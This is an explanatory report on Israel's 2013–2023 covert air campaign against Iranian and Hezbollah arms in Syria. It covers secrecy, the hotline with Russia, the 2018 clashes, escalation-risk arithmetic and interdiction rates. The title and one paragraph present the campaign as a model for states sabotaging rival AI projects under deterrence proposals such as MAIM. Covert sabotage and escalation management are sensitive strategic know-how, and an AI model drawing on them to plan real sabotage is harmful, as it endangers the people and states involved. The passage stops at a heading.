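# Israel's campaign between the wars as a model for continuous sabotage of rival AI projects

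## What was Israel's campaign between the wars?

The campaign between the wars is the Israeli military's name for its continuing operations, short of open war, to weaken Israel's enemies and delay the next war. It began in January 2013 with an air strike on a convoy in Syria. Over the next ten years it grew to hundreds of missions against Hezbollah, Iranian forces and eventually the Syrian state, and Israel seldom admitted to them at the time. The period between wars ended on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian movement Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Hezbollah opened fire across the Lebanese border the next day. Israel and Iran fought each other openly in June 2025 and again in 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) reports that some 200 Israeli fighter jets took part in the first attacks of the 2025 war.

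### The parties

Israel's closest opponent was Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite movement that is both a political party and an army. In *New IDF Strategy Goes Public*, Herzog (2015) estimated that it had more than 100,000 rockets and could fire over 1,500 a day for weeks. Iran backs Hezbollah through the Quds Force, the branch of its Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad and arms allied groups. Qasem Soleimani commanded the Quds Force until the United States killed him in January 2020.

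Weapons for Hezbollah travelled from Iran to Lebanon through Syria, whose president, Bashar al-Assad, had been fighting a civil war since 2011. Iran and Hezbollah sent men to keep him in power, partly because of this route. *The Campaign between Wars at a Crossroads* (Shelah and Valensi, 2023) cites an estimate that about 5,000 Hezbollah fighters were in the battles around the town of al-Qusayr by May 2013. The memorandum is a history and critique of the campaign's first decade. Ofer Shelah sat on the Israeli parliament's defence committee for the first six of those years, and he and Valensi spoke off the record with senior people who had run the operations.

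Russia was the last to intervene, on 30 September 2015, to save Assad. At its peak the Russian force had about 70 fighter aircraft, 4,000 soldiers and modern air defences, including the long-range S-400 system. Russia was not Israel's enemy, so Israeli pilots now had to bomb Russia's partners without killing Russians.

### From the 2006 war to the first strikes

In the summer of 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon for 33 days and did badly. Khalidi, in *Original English Translation of the 2015 Gadi Eisenkot IDF Strategy*, partly blames a new combat doctrine, written in language borrowed from French philosophy, which led officers to misread or ignore their orders. The army dropped the doctrine and spent most of a decade rethinking how it used force. Gadi Eisenkot, chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, trace the campaign between the wars to the same conflict.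 In the Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars*, published in 2019, they write that Israel had until then either prepared for wars or fought them, and that the destruction of 2006 and new threats pushed the army to look for something in between.

The war also left the border quiet. Neither side wanted to fight again, but the quiet was a problem for Israel because Hezbollah could use every peaceful year to rearm with better weapons than before.

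Israel had attacked weapons programmes in earlier decades, though rarely. Shelah and Valensi explain that Israeli governments mostly let their enemies arm because using force to stop them would have meant war. They made exceptions for weapons that would change the military balance altogether. In the early 1960s the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent explosive envelopes to German scientists who were building missiles for Egypt. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osiraq nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another reactor at Deir ez-Zor in Syria in 2007. These were covert or one-off operations against exceptional threats, whereas the campaign between the wars used force continually, against targets as ordinary as trucks.

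Syria's civil war made that possible. Advanced weapons might move from the disintegrating state to Lebanon, and a government fighting to survive was unlikely to open a second front over a lost convoy. In 2012 Shay Shabtai, a colonel in the army's planning directorate, published an article urging the army to treat the period between wars as a separate campaign with its own doctrine. The first strike came a few months later, in January 2013. According to foreign reports, the target was a convoy taking SA-17 anti-aircraft missiles to Lebanon. Syria admitted that Israel had struck but denied that any such convoy existed. A few days later Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, hinted that Israel was responsible.

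Most sources count six attacks in 2013 and two in 2014. The targets were anti-aircraft missiles, anti-ship missiles and two types of surface-to-surface missile, the Fateh-110 and the Scud-D. Israel let convoys of anti-tank missiles and surface-to-surface rockets through, reserving for itself the right to decide which weapons Hezbollah could have.

These strikes were preventive action, meaning force used to stop a future capability when no attack is imminent. The raid on Osiraq is the classic example, since the reactor could not have harmed anyone in Israel that year. Pre-emptive action is force used against an attack believed to be imminent, as in Israel's strike of 25 August 2024. JNS's *Reshaping the battlefield* describes that strike as aimed at an attack Hezbollah had planned in revenge for the killing of its chief of staff. By these definitions most of the campaign was preventive, though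 Eisenkot and Siboni call it "preemptive", because Hezbollah might have kept a missile on a Syrian truck in storage for years.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening to punish the act or showing that it will fail. Hezbollah deterred Israel by signaling that it would retaliate for strikes on Lebanese soil, and Israel mostly kept its bombing to the Syrian side of the border. Sabotage is deliberate damage to an opponent's equipment, plants or projects, usually by covert means. In August 2019, drones struck a Hezbollah district of Beirut and, according to later leaks, hit equipment for making precise missiles. Sabotage is a method that a state can use for prevention, deterrence or both.

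### The 2015 "IDF Strategy"

The strikes had gone on for two years before Israel published any doctrine for them. In August 2015 Eisenkot published "IDF Strategy", a 33-page paper by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the first of its kind the army had released. The Belfer Center has an English text, titled *Israel Defense Forces Strategy Document*. The paper divides military activity into Routine, Emergency and War, and places the campaign between the wars under Routine, along with the daily guarding of the borders.

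The campaign's purpose, in that text, is to preserve and extend what the last war achieved, through a series of smaller objectives "designed to prevent war". There are four:

- to weaken hostile forces;
- to limit their ability to strengthen themselves;
- to create the best conditions for victory in a future war;
- to build legitimacy for Israeli action and deny it to the enemy.

The third aim seems at odds with the promise to prevent war. A few paragraphs earlier, the goal in Routine is more modestly to delay the next confrontation "as much as possible". Together, the passages suggest that the army expected another war and wanted it to come later and on better terms. Eisenkot and Siboni also wrote of delay in 2019. The wording affects how one judges the result, because a war that breaks out after ten years would break a promise to prevent war but not a promise to delay it. But Eisenkot set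 a harder test elsewhere. Shelah and Valensi quote him as writing that being drawn into all-out war, or even a war of attrition, would mean that the doctrine had failed.

The strategy combines covert and open action. The covert action takes place outside Israel's borders, in short, controlled operations guided by precise intelligence. The open action is meant to show the enemy where Israel's restraint ends. Legal, economic, diplomatic and media efforts are supposed to accompany both. In the paper, disrupting enemy capabilities is one component of deterrence, and many deterrent actions are part of the campaign. Herzog, a retired brigadier general who had helped to develop IDF strategy, likewise took the paper to mean that deterrence now needed constant boosting and that the campaign was the way to do it.

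A short passage extends the approach to states that don't border Israel, and its principles include offensive action inside the target country. Iran is the obvious candidate, although the paper never mentions its nuclear programme, as both Herzog and Khalidi noticed. Khalidi's larger complaint was about purpose. "Initiative and action to what end?" he asked, while granting that the answer had to come from politicians and not from generals. It was a fair question in 2015, and eight years later Shelah and Valensi were still asking Israel to define an end state by which to measure the campaign.

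### How the targets widened

Russia's arrival slowed the campaign for more than a year, and Israel struck mostly close to the Lebanese border during that time. The pace picked up from February 2017, once the two air forces had learned to avoid each other. By then Israel had two newer worries.

One was the "precision project," the Israeli name for Iran's effort to give Hezbollah precision-guided missiles, which, unlike unguided rockets, can steer to a chosen target. Iran first tried to send complete missiles through Syria, some of them built in Syrian plants. After Israel stopped many of these shipments, Iran and Hezbollah moved the work to Lebanon, where they set out to convert old rockets and build new missiles.

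The other was the Iranian presence in Syria itself. Eisenkot later recalled telling the cabinet in 2017 that Soleimani planned to station 100,000 Shiite fighters along Israel's border, and recommending a campaign against the Quds Force. Iran assembled a smaller force, which the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) puts at up to 20,000 foreign fighters, with Iranian forces and their allies in nearly 40 facilities by April 2018. Israel struck a militia base at al-Kiswah on 2 December 2017, and from then on devoted a growing share of the campaign to such bases. Syria and the Quds Force both fired back in 2018.

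That April Eisenkot revised the strategy. The new version gave the campaign its own chapter and a longer list of goals, including preserving the army's freedom to operate and raising Israel's value as an ally. Military Intelligence took over control of the campaign from the air force. Shelah and Valensi suspect that the army gave strategic meaning to a run of tactical successes after the fact. The sequence of events supports them to some degree, since each edition of the strategy described a campaign that was already under way.

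From 2019 Israel extended the campaign to the sea, where it set out to stop ships carrying weapons to Syria, or Iranian oil whose sale helped to pay for Hezbollah. Reports also attribute to Israel the 2021 attacks on two Iranian ships, the Shahr-e Kord and the Saviz, a spy ship. The campaign reached Iran as well. A Wall Street Journal report that Daily Alert summarised in April 2022 describes Israeli strikes there with small quadcopter drones. Some of the attacks in Iran that Shelah and Valensi mention were not necessarily connected with the nuclear programme or with arms. Leaks and briefings suggested that the aim was to turn Iranians against their government.

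In Syria, about half of the air strikes in 2022 hit targets belonging to the Syrian state. Four strikes that year temporarily closed the international airports of Damascus or Aleppo. In January 2023, attacks were reported as far away as the Iraqi border. Bombing an airport may stop a shipment, but Shelah and Valensi infer that Israel also wanted to hurt Assad until he pressed Iran to leave. They doubt that he could have done so even if he had wanted to. The campaign had begun with strikes on trucks carrying missiles, and it was now trying to change the policies of Syria and Iran.

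### How many strikes?

Totals for Amikam Norkin's five years as commander of the Israeli air force came out at about the time he stepped down in April 2022. The Jerusalem Post reported 408 missions, 1,200 targets and more than 5,500 munitions. The New Arab's *Israel says it dropped 5,500 bombs on Arab states* (2022) repeated the numbers and added that they included the bombing of Gaza in May 2021.

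The figure of 1,200 targets over five years cannot be a full total, and it almost certainly leaves Gaza out. Israel struck around 1,500 targets in the eleven-day Gaza war of 2021 alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war*, yet the Jerusalem Post lists only 174 for that whole year. A narrower air force count also supports this reading. Binnie's *Israeli Air Force releases airstrike figures* reports 955 targets and 4,239 weapons over three years for the campaign by itself, mainly in Syria.

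A second discrepancy is harder to explain. Israel Hayom's *The IAF is not just another branch of Israel's military* (2022) gives the same 408 missions but 2,259 targets and 9,175 missiles. Adding Gaza would not account for the gap of about 1,060 targets, because the Gaza total is larger than that. Perhaps the two newspapers used different definitions of a target. Breaking Defense points out that the Israeli military does not define the word in its statistics. The number of missions is firmer, and comes to about three every two weeks. That fits a remark by Israel's chief of staff, quoted by Crisis Group, that Israel carried out at least one operation a week against Iran somewhere in the Middle East.

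Outsiders saw only a fraction of the attacks. The Hill reports that Amir Eshel, Norkin's predecessor, spoke of more than 100 by 2017. Shelah and Valensi's chart of attacks in Syria shows 22 from 2013 to 2017.

Over ten years, Israel repeatedly damaged its rivals' growing capabilities, mostly without admitting it. This record interests people who discuss sabotage of AI projects because some proposals depend on governments being able to do something similar without starting a war. One is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

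## How were the strikes kept below open war before October 2023, and when did that fail?

Israel could bomb Syria for a decade without a war mainly because Bashar al-Assad could not risk one. Israel also made it easier for its enemies not to respond. It said little about the strikes, tried to spare Hezbollah's men while destroying their weapons, left Lebanon mostly alone and called the Russians before some attacks. These precautions fell short three times in 2018, though no war followed. Syria shot down an Israeli jet, Iranian forces fired rockets at the Israeli-held Golan Heights, and a Syrian missile killed 15 Russians.

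### Silence

Israel had tried silence before, after its 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor, which Ehud Olmert, then prime minister, forbade his staff to discuss. George W. Bush later wrote that Olmert did not want to "back Syria into a corner and force Assad to retaliate", and a former Olmert aide confirmed this to Reuters. *Israeli Silence on Syria Is Strategic*, a Reuters report on the first strike of the campaign that The Forward published in January 2013, describes the same thinking. The Syrian and Iranian leaders would know who had bombed them, but they could pretend that little had happened if Israel didn't boast about it.

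Israel had other reasons to keep quiet. Turkey and Jordan could keep dealing with it discreetly as long as nobody forced them to take a public position. Israel also avoided an argument about whether it had broken international law, although Giora Eiland, a former national security adviser, thought this was a secondary motive. Military censors barred the Israeli media from reporting anything about the strike from Israeli sources because, the former aide explained, many people in the region assume a country's press speaks for its government.

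But Israel was open about its rules. Earlier that week, officials had repeatedly warned that they would not let Hezbollah get chemical weapons or advanced Russian missiles. The warnings stopped when news of the strike came out. An enemy could therefore learn what would provoke an attack without having to respond to a public claim that Israel had carried one out.

Syria also had something to hide. It blamed Israel for the 2007 raid but described the target as a disused military building, according to *What Happened to Israel's Policy of Ambiguity vis-à-vis Syria?*, a 2018 article by Shmuel Even for the Israeli research institute INSS. Admitting that the target was a reactor would have brought the kind of Western pressure that Libya and Iraq had faced. Syria's denial of the January 2013 convoy fits the same pattern.

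*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) offers a general theory of why enemies sometimes help keep each other's secrets. One of its cases is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots fought American ones from late 1950. American intelligence soon found out, and the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, but Washington kept the secret for decades.

*Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of the book, explains the reasoning. Both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and publicity threatened that. Hawks at home might push a leader into a response he did not want, and the two sides might misread each other, since adversaries tend to assume the worst. By intervening secretly, a state shows that it cares enough to fight but wants to avoid an open provocation. This can work even when the secret is out, because a government can more easily ignore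 something it knows than something its enemy has announced.

By Carson's own count, the theory correctly explains 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. The reviewers in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), admire it but find gaps. John Schuessler doubts that hawks would have so much influence, or that enemies would find it so hard to understand each other, if a bigger war were as plainly bad for everyone as the theory requires. Dan Reiter points out that a state can only hide a fairly small operation, so the military task may determine whether it acts covertly before anyone thinks about escalation. He also thinks nobody has properly explained why pretending to keep an operation secret works when everyone knows about it.

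The theory only partly fits Syria. Carson's cases mostly involve outsiders secretly helping one side in somebody else's war, whereas Israel bombed the Syrian state's allies on Syrian territory, and later the state itself. Winter-Levy notes that the book barely covers armed groups such as Hezbollah. Syria also often accused Israel within hours, whereas the United States hid the Soviet pilots' role. Israel's silence spared Assad a public taunt but could not hide the attacks from his people. Writing for INSS, Even thought that the silence helped Assad hold back, but that the civil war was the main reason he did.

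### Weapons before people

Israel had a policy of warning Hezbollah's men before it bombed their convoys, and sometimes telephoned their bases to tell them to leave. On 15 April 2020, an Israeli missile exploded near a jeep carrying three Hezbollah men, just inside Syria on the road from Lebanon. The men ran, came back for their bags and walked away before a second missile destroyed the jeep. An intelligence official quoted in The New York Times' *Warning Shots* (2020) said the first missile had missed on purpose. The army had used similar warnings in Gaza, where it called them a "knock on the roof", and the version for vehicles became known as the "knock on the bumper".

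Israeli strikes in Syria had by then killed hundreds of Iranians, Syrians and foreign militiamen. According to a member of the pro-Iranian alliance, they had killed as few as 16 members of Hezbollah since 2013. He had reasons to play down Hezbollah's losses, but other evidence suggests that such deaths were rare and that many were deliberate. The Iran Primer (2018), a USIP website, reports that a strike on the Golan in January 2015 killed six Hezbollah fighters and an Iranian general. Another strike that December killed Samir Quntar, a senior figure in the movement. Two more members died in an attack in August 2019, which Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, said had stopped them from launching drones at Israel. If the total of 16 is right, these three attacks caused nine of the deaths, and all other strikes since 2013 caused only seven.

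Hezbollah's response to the attack on the jeep was also limited. Two days after the attack, according to Israel, Hezbollah members cut the border fence and hung up a poster of their leaders and Qasem Soleimani. Long War Journal's *Hezbollah responds to recent warnings from Israel* (2020) reports that the fence was cut in three places. Amin Hoteit, a retired Lebanese general close to Hezbollah, told The New York Times that the response had caused no casualties because the Israeli strike had caused none.

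The warnings had a drawback. In the jeep attack, they let the men rescue the equipment Israel wanted to destroy. Yossi Cohen, the head of the Mossad, opposed the whole approach. He argued that Israel should kill members of a terrorist organisation when operations required it, and should not spare them for fear of their response. The army believed the unwritten rules had let it hit Hezbollah repeatedly without an all-out war, and it mostly got its way.

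Israel was much more willing to kill Iranians. International Crisis Group observes that Iran and its allies absorbed most of the strikes and retaliated only occasionally, mainly after heavy casualties. That supports the army's side of the argument, because Israel's enemies seem to have cared more about losing men than losing missiles.

### Different rules for Syria and Lebanon

After the 2006 war, Israel and Hezbollah deterred each other. International Crisis Group's *Israel, Hizbollah and Iran* (2018), which draws on interviews with Israeli officials, says that Israel tended to hesitate before striking Hezbollah's arms shipments, even when it had found long-range missiles and conditions were ideal. Israel became more aggressive after Hezbollah entered the Syrian war. Its military believed that it could also bomb missile plants in Lebanon without starting a full war, but Hezbollah's threat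 to retaliate mostly deterred it from doing so.

Israel also feared Hezbollah attacks from the Golan, which would keep the group's supporters in Lebanon out of the line of fire and make it harder for Israel to justify hitting back at them. Israeli officials at first wanted a zone about 20 km deep without hostile forces. After Russia intervened and Assad's side began to win, they asked for 60 km but grudgingly accepted Syrian troops inside the zone.

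Another rule was that Israel would answer any fire into territory it controlled, deliberate or not. Until September 2016 it always retaliated against the Syrian government, as the sovereign power. The rule was meant to keep the border quiet, but it gave Syrian rebels under pressure a reason to fire into Israeli-held territory, so that Israel would shoot at Assad's army. Israel eventually began firing back at the rebels too.

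By February 2018, the International Crisis Group thought the rules between Israel and Hezbollah had eroded and the two sides might have to work out new ones by attacking each other. It warned that a wider war could be one miscalculation away.

Israel's enemies also had reasons to hold back, few of which Israel had created. Assad was fighting for survival. Even in July 2022, Carmit Valensi and Eden Kaduri, in INSS's *Five Good Years for the Campaign between Wars in Syria*, expected no response from him because he was still weak. He had also told Iran not to attack Israel from Syrian territory. Al Majalla's *Why Syria and Iran are letting Israeli air strikes go unanswered* suggests he hoped to be rewarded for his silence. Iran knew Israel would have the advantage in a direct fight, but Valensi and Kaduri warned that Iran might lose patience as the attacks mounted.

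### The hotline with Russia

Netanyahu flew to Moscow on 21 September 2015, before Russia began bombing Syria. He and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a mechanism to stop their pilots from clashing by mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel, Russia agree to consult on military operations over Syria* (2015). By October a hotline connected the Russian air base at Hmeimim, on the Syrian coast, with an Israeli air force command post. Israel staffed its end with Russian speakers.

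The military term for such contacts is deconfliction, which means preventing accidental clashes. Amidror (2018), a retired Israeli general, insists in *Common objectives, separate interests* that Israel did not coordinate its strikes with Russia, because neither government wanted Russia to appear responsible for them. Israel warned the Russians of an attack so that they could keep out of the way, but did not ask for permission. Amidror credits the hotline with helping Israel carry out hundreds of strikes after 2015 without harming a single Russian soldier. This also took a lot of intelligence work, because Russian and Syrian troops often shared bases.

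The hotline could only prevent accidents. Russia could have used its S-400 missiles to stop the strikes, but chose not to. Al Majalla describes a bargain in which Russia promised not to interfere with attacks on Iranian weapons sites and to persuade Iran to keep its forces at least 80 km from the Israeli border. Russia struggled to persuade Iran, but it had some reason not to interfere with the strikes, since Iran was its rival for influence in Syria as well as its partner in the war.

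### Israel starts to admit the strikes

According to Shmuel Even's INSS article, a policy of ambiguity has three requirements and ends if any one of them is not met. The attack must be clandestine, the attacker must not admit to it, and the secrecy must last longer than military needs alone would justify.

Israeli leaders stopped meeting the second requirement in 2017. In March, Netanyahu said that Israel attacked whenever it had the intelligence and the operational opportunity. In August, Amir Eshel, the outgoing air force commander, told the newspaper Haaretz that his pilots had attacked "under the radar" to avoid dragging Israel into a war.

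Israel went on to acknowledge more of its strikes. In March 2018 it officially took responsibility for the 2007 reactor raid. By September an Israeli military official was saying that the country had hit more than 200 Iranian targets in Syria in 18 months. In January 2019 Israel struck in broad daylight and announced the attacks on Twitter as they happened, according to Wermenbol (2019). Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, said the policy had changed because Israel was stepping up its attacks on Iran's forces. Wermenbol also links the change to the fact that Assad's survival was no longer in doubt.

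According to Even, leaks and hints from politicians were mostly to blame for the earlier disclosures. The censor found it hard to defend secrecy in court when foreign newspapers had already published much of the story. He worried that an enemy would take a loud official announcement as a challenge, especially if it included threats. Articles based on anonymous sources seemed less dangerous to him.

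Syria did not go to war over the announcements, and Israel continued to bomb it for years afterwards, which is a reason not to give silence too much credit for preventing war. Silence probably mattered most at the beginning, when nobody could be sure how Assad would react, and less once everyone was used to the strikes. Israel did not give up silence for good, either. Ynet's *Israeli operation in Syria signals return to ambiguity* reports that after Assad's fall Israel openly claimed its attacks for some months, then declined to confirm the details of a commando raid near Damascus.

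### The clashes of February to May 2018

On 10 February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, where a helicopter shot it down. Israel bombed the T-4 air base near Palmyra, from which Iran had launched the drone. Syrian anti-aircraft fire then hit an Israeli F-16, which crashed in northern Israel. The War Zone's *Rockets Fly Over The Golan Heights* (2018) reports that an F-15 was also damaged. Israel responded by bombing eight Syrian and four Iranian targets. *Who Can Prevent a War Between Israel and Iran?*, a New York Times opinion article from that spring, treats Putin's intervention in the February crisis as proof that Russia could prevent a war. The article was arguing for more Russian mediation, so it may give Putin too much credit.

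The restraint on killing Iranians, at least, broke down next. On 9 April missiles hit T-4 again and killed seven Iranian military advisers. Names and photographs of the dead circulated online, and Ali Akbar Velayati, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, promised the attack would "not go unanswered". A week later an Israeli military source reportedly confirmed Israel was responsible. Israel then leaked details of five bases Iran was allegedly using in Syria and named three Revolutionary Guards officers, apparently to show what it could hit if Iran retaliated.

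The Iran Primer lists two more attacks attributed to Israel on bases used by Iran. The first, at the end of April, killed at least 26 people, 11 of them Iranian, and reportedly destroyed 200 missiles. The second, south of Damascus on 8 May, killed 15, including eight Iranians. Iran had put up with many attacks on its depots, but its leaders found it harder to ignore a growing list of dead officers after publicly promising revenge. This resembles the domestic pressure Carson describes, although the deaths might have been enough to provoke Iran without the publicity.

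On the night of 9–10 May, Iranian forces fired rockets at Israeli positions on the Golan. Israel counted about 20, while *Iran's Miscalculated Escalation in the Golan* (Nadimi, 2018) gives about 30. Israeli defences shot down four, and Israel said the rest had fallen in Syria. It was reportedly the first time Iran had attacked Israel itself rather than through an allied group.

Israel answered with what its military called by far its largest strike in Syria during the campaign. It hit 60 or 70 Iranian targets, depending on the source, including headquarters, intelligence posts and a weapons store at Damascus airport. Israel also bombed Syrian batteries that fired at its aircraft. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group in Britain, counted at least 23 dead.

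Nadimi thinks Iran meant its attack to be proportionate to the strike on T-4. Iran used unguided rockets, some with a range of only 20 km, and held back accurate missiles such as the Fateh, if it still had any in Syria. It may not have expected such a large Israeli response. The attack did not deter further strikes, if that was Iran's aim.

Both sides then took steps to stop the fighting. Israel had warned Russia beforehand, and Netanyahu told Assad that the targets were Iranian and that Israel would hit Syrian forces only if they joined in. According to DW, defence minister Avigdor Lieberman said he hoped the episode was over. Iran never claimed responsibility for the rockets. Syrian military sources said their own side had fired them, and Iran's foreign ministry accused Israel of inventing pretexts. Israel had by now largely given up deniability, but Iran could still stop without publicly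 admitting defeat by denying its part in the exchange.

### The loss of the Russian Il-20

On the evening of 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked a site at Latakia. Israel said equipment for making accurate weapons was about to go from the site to Hezbollah. Syrian gunners fired more than 20 missiles in reply. One hit a Russian Ilyushin-20 reconnaissance plane about 35 km off the coast as it returned to Hmeimim, killing all 15 people on board.

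Israel had warned Russia over the hotline that night, but the two governments disagreed about how early. Russia said the warning came less than a minute before the strike. An Israeli officer quoted in Ynet's *Senior official* said it was more than a minute. Another official told Linn, Shoval and Kahana (2018), in *Russia blames Israel 'entirely' for plane shot down over Syria*, that it was "much more than one minute", and The Jerusalem Post's *Russia* reports that the army claimed several minutes. The Israeli answers are strangely vague, since Israel had a recording of the call and played it to the Russians in Moscow.

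In the Washington Institute's *After the Ilyushin Crash*, Assaf Orion, a retired Israeli brigadier general, instead measured the time between Israel's call and the Syrian barrage. According to Russia's own timeline, the call came at 21:39 and the barrage at 22:03. A competent air controller could have moved the plane to safety in those 24 minutes. Both complaints could be justified. Israel may have called too late to warn the Russians fairly of the bombs, and the Russians may still have had time to save their plane from the Syrian missiles.

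Russia also said that the Israeli caller had mentioned only "industrial facilities" in northern Syria, so the Russian command ordered the plane back to base, which took it into the path of the missiles. It accused the Israeli pilots of using the Il-20 as cover. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile hit. In the BBC's *Russia blames Israel after military plane shot down off Syria*, the broadcaster's defence correspondent pointed out that a slow turboprop looks very different on radar from four F-16s. The Syrians should also have known that a Russian plane was coming in to land. The accusation about the location is harder to assess without the recording.

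The hotline connected Israel with Russia but not with the Syrians who were doing the shooting. It relied on the Russians to track their own aircraft and restrain their Syrian allies' gunners. The Russians failed to do so during a barrage that, according to Israel, lasted more than 40 minutes.

Russia also complained that Israel seldom called. According to the blog Romeo Squared (2018), Russia said it had used the hotline 310 times to announce its own operations near Israeli territory, while Israel had called only 25 times. If Amidror is right that Israel had carried out hundreds of strikes since 2015, it must have made most of them without a call, unless each call covered many strikes. Israel may not have called about many targets because they were far from any Russians. It also had a good reason to call late, since anything it told the Russians might reach the Syrians before the strike.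 A longer warning would have made an accident with Russia less likely but given the target more time to escape or shoot back.

Putin at first called the loss "a chain of tragic, chance events". His defence ministry then blamed Israel entirely, and on 24 September Russia announced it would send Syria the S-300, a long-range anti-aircraft missile system. Molenda (2018), in *Russia to Deliver S-300 Systems to Syria After Air Accident*, reports that Russia had cancelled the same delivery earlier that year after Israeli objections. By early October Russia had delivered the equipment, including four launchers, and said it would train Syrian crews within three months.

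Some of Netanyahu's opponents declared that Israel would have to stop flying over Syria. Orion predicted instead that Russia would try to keep control of the missiles and might let the strikes go on, which is broadly what happened. Israeli and Russian officers met in Moscow that December to discuss improvements to the hotline, and in February 2022 Russia was still promising to maintain it. Russia had tolerated the strikes for years, but it could withdraw that tolerance. Valensi and Kaduri of INSS mention S-300 fire at an Israeli plane in May 2022 and interpret it as a message from Moscow. The next month Israel bombed Damascus airport, and Russia submitted a resolution to the UN Security Council condemning the attacks.

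### Beirut and the ships

In August 2019 Israel broke its usual rule against striking in Lebanon, while keeping to its rule about casualties. Its drones attacked missile-making equipment in Beirut before dawn, when nobody was around. A senior Middle Eastern intelligence official told The New York Times that the hour was chosen to avoid killing members of Hezbollah. In September Hezbollah fired an anti-tank missile across the border near Avivim and narrowly missed an Israeli army vehicle. A hit could have killed soldiers and left Israel with a much harder decision about how to respond.

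In its attacks on shipping from 2019 to 2021, as on land, Israel mainly targeted cargo and seldom claimed responsibility. The hotline between the two air forces was of little use because it covered Syrian airspace, far from where the ships were attacked.

The larger failures came after October 2023. In one, Iran attacked Israel directly from its own territory for the first time, after Israel struck the Iranian consulate in Damascus in April 2024.

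### How small risks add up

A campaign can be very safe on any given night and still be likely to go wrong eventually. Suppose that each mission has a probability *p* of causing a major clash, and that the missions are independent of each other. The chance of getting through one mission without a clash is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* missions is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one clash is therefore:

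1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to the 408 missions from Norkin's five years as air force commander. The rates are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones.

| Risk per mission | Chance of at least one major clash in 408 missions | Missions needed for an even chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | about 87% | about 138 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | about 34% | about 693 |

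At Norkin's pace of roughly 80 missions a year, a clash would become more likely than not in under two years at the higher rate and in about eight and a half years at the lower one. To keep the total risk over 408 missions to 10%, Israel would have needed a risk of about 1 in 3,900 per mission. A commander would find it very hard to tell that rate from 1 in 1,000 by experience, since almost every mission would end without a clash at either rate.

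If the loss of the F-16, the rockets of 10 May and the loss of the Il-20 all count as serious incidents, there were three in 408 missions, or roughly 0.7% per mission. None of them became a war, so the risk of war was presumably lower, but three cases are far too few to say how much lower.

The risks of successive strikes are not independent. All three incidents happened in 2018, and the chance of that clustering in a single year would be only about 1 in 25 if they were spread at random over five years. In April and May, each strike that killed Iranians made a response more likely. Learning can reduce later risks, as when Israel and Russia tried to improve their hotline after the loss of the Il-20.

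Uncertainty about the rate also changes the answer. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.1%, the chance of at least one clash is the average of 87% and 34%, or about 60%. Putting the average rate of 0.3% into the formula gives 71%, which is too high. The formula also treats every mission as equally dangerous, but a strike on an empty warehouse in a quiet month carried much less risk than the attack on T-4 in April 2018. Israel could lower the total risk by choosing its targets and timing carefully, but it could not eliminate the risk while it kept flying, because part of it depended on Syrian gunners, Russian controllers and how much Iran was willing to tolerate.

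## Did the strikes stop Iran and Hezbollah from arming in Syria and Lebanon?

The strikes partly succeeded. They helped stop Iran from building a large missile force in Syria, and they probably kept Hezbollah's stock of accurate missiles well below what it wanted. But Hezbollah still became the most heavily armed non-state force in the world. Israeli commanders liked to measure success by the share of Iranian shipments they stopped, but a stockpile can grow even when most shipments are stopped. Neither that share nor the size of the stockpile measures how much of it Hezbollah could use once a war began.

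### The share of shipments stopped

The best-known estimate of how many weapons Israel stopped comes from Aviv Kohavi, who succeeded Eisenkot as chief of staff. In January 2023, days before he retired, he told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had carried out 52 operations in 2022 and was now stopping "more than 90%" of the weapons on their way into Syria. His interviewer had mentioned an army report that put the share at 70%. Kohavi conceded that some weapons still got in and said that Israel hunted for those afterwards.

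Another Israeli officer, Amikam Norkin, said of the campaign, "It's not 100 percent success," in an interview that Iran Times (2022) summarised. Kohavi told a conference in December 2022 that some Iranian weapons had reached Hezbollah. In the same speech, which The Jerusalem Post reported, he described an attack on a convoy of 25 trucks near the Iraqi border, in which Israel knew that the weapons were in the eighth truck.

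Nobody outside the Israeli military can check the 90%, and Israel can only count the shipments it knows about. If it detects 100 shipments and stops 90, it will report a success rate of 90%, but if another 50 crossed unnoticed, the true rate is 60%. Kohavi's figure covered only weapons entering Syria, so it left out anything that Iran's allies built in Syria or Lebanon, or that Iran flew straight to Beirut. He had earlier told JNS that Israel had closed 80% of Iran's smuggling routes to Syria. That figure is even harder to interpret, because Iran could send more along the routes that stayed open.

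### How a stockpile grows anyway

A campaign can stop most of an enemy's supply and still leave the enemy stronger every year. Suppose, hypothetically, that Iran sends the parts for 300 accurate missiles a year and Israel stops 90% of them. Hezbollah would still gain 30 missiles a year and have 300 after ten years, compared with 3,000 if there had been no strikes.

Stopping 90% of the weapons instead of 70% cuts the number that get through by two-thirds. After ten years, Hezbollah would have had 300 missiles instead of 900. But Iran could cancel out the improvement by sending three times as many.

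More generally, if Iran sends *s* missiles a year and Israel stops a share *r* of them, the stockpile changes each year by:

(1 − *r*)*s* + *p* − *d*

Here *p* is the number of missiles that Hezbollah and its allies make locally, and *d* is the number that Israel destroys in storage or Hezbollah fires. Intercepting shipments affects only the first part of the formula. In Lebanon, *d* was close to zero before October 2023, because Israel was mostly unwilling to bomb there and Hezbollah was saving its weapons for a war. Missiles that reached Lebanon therefore tended to stay there, and Iran had a strong incentive to increase local production.

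### Hezbollah's rockets

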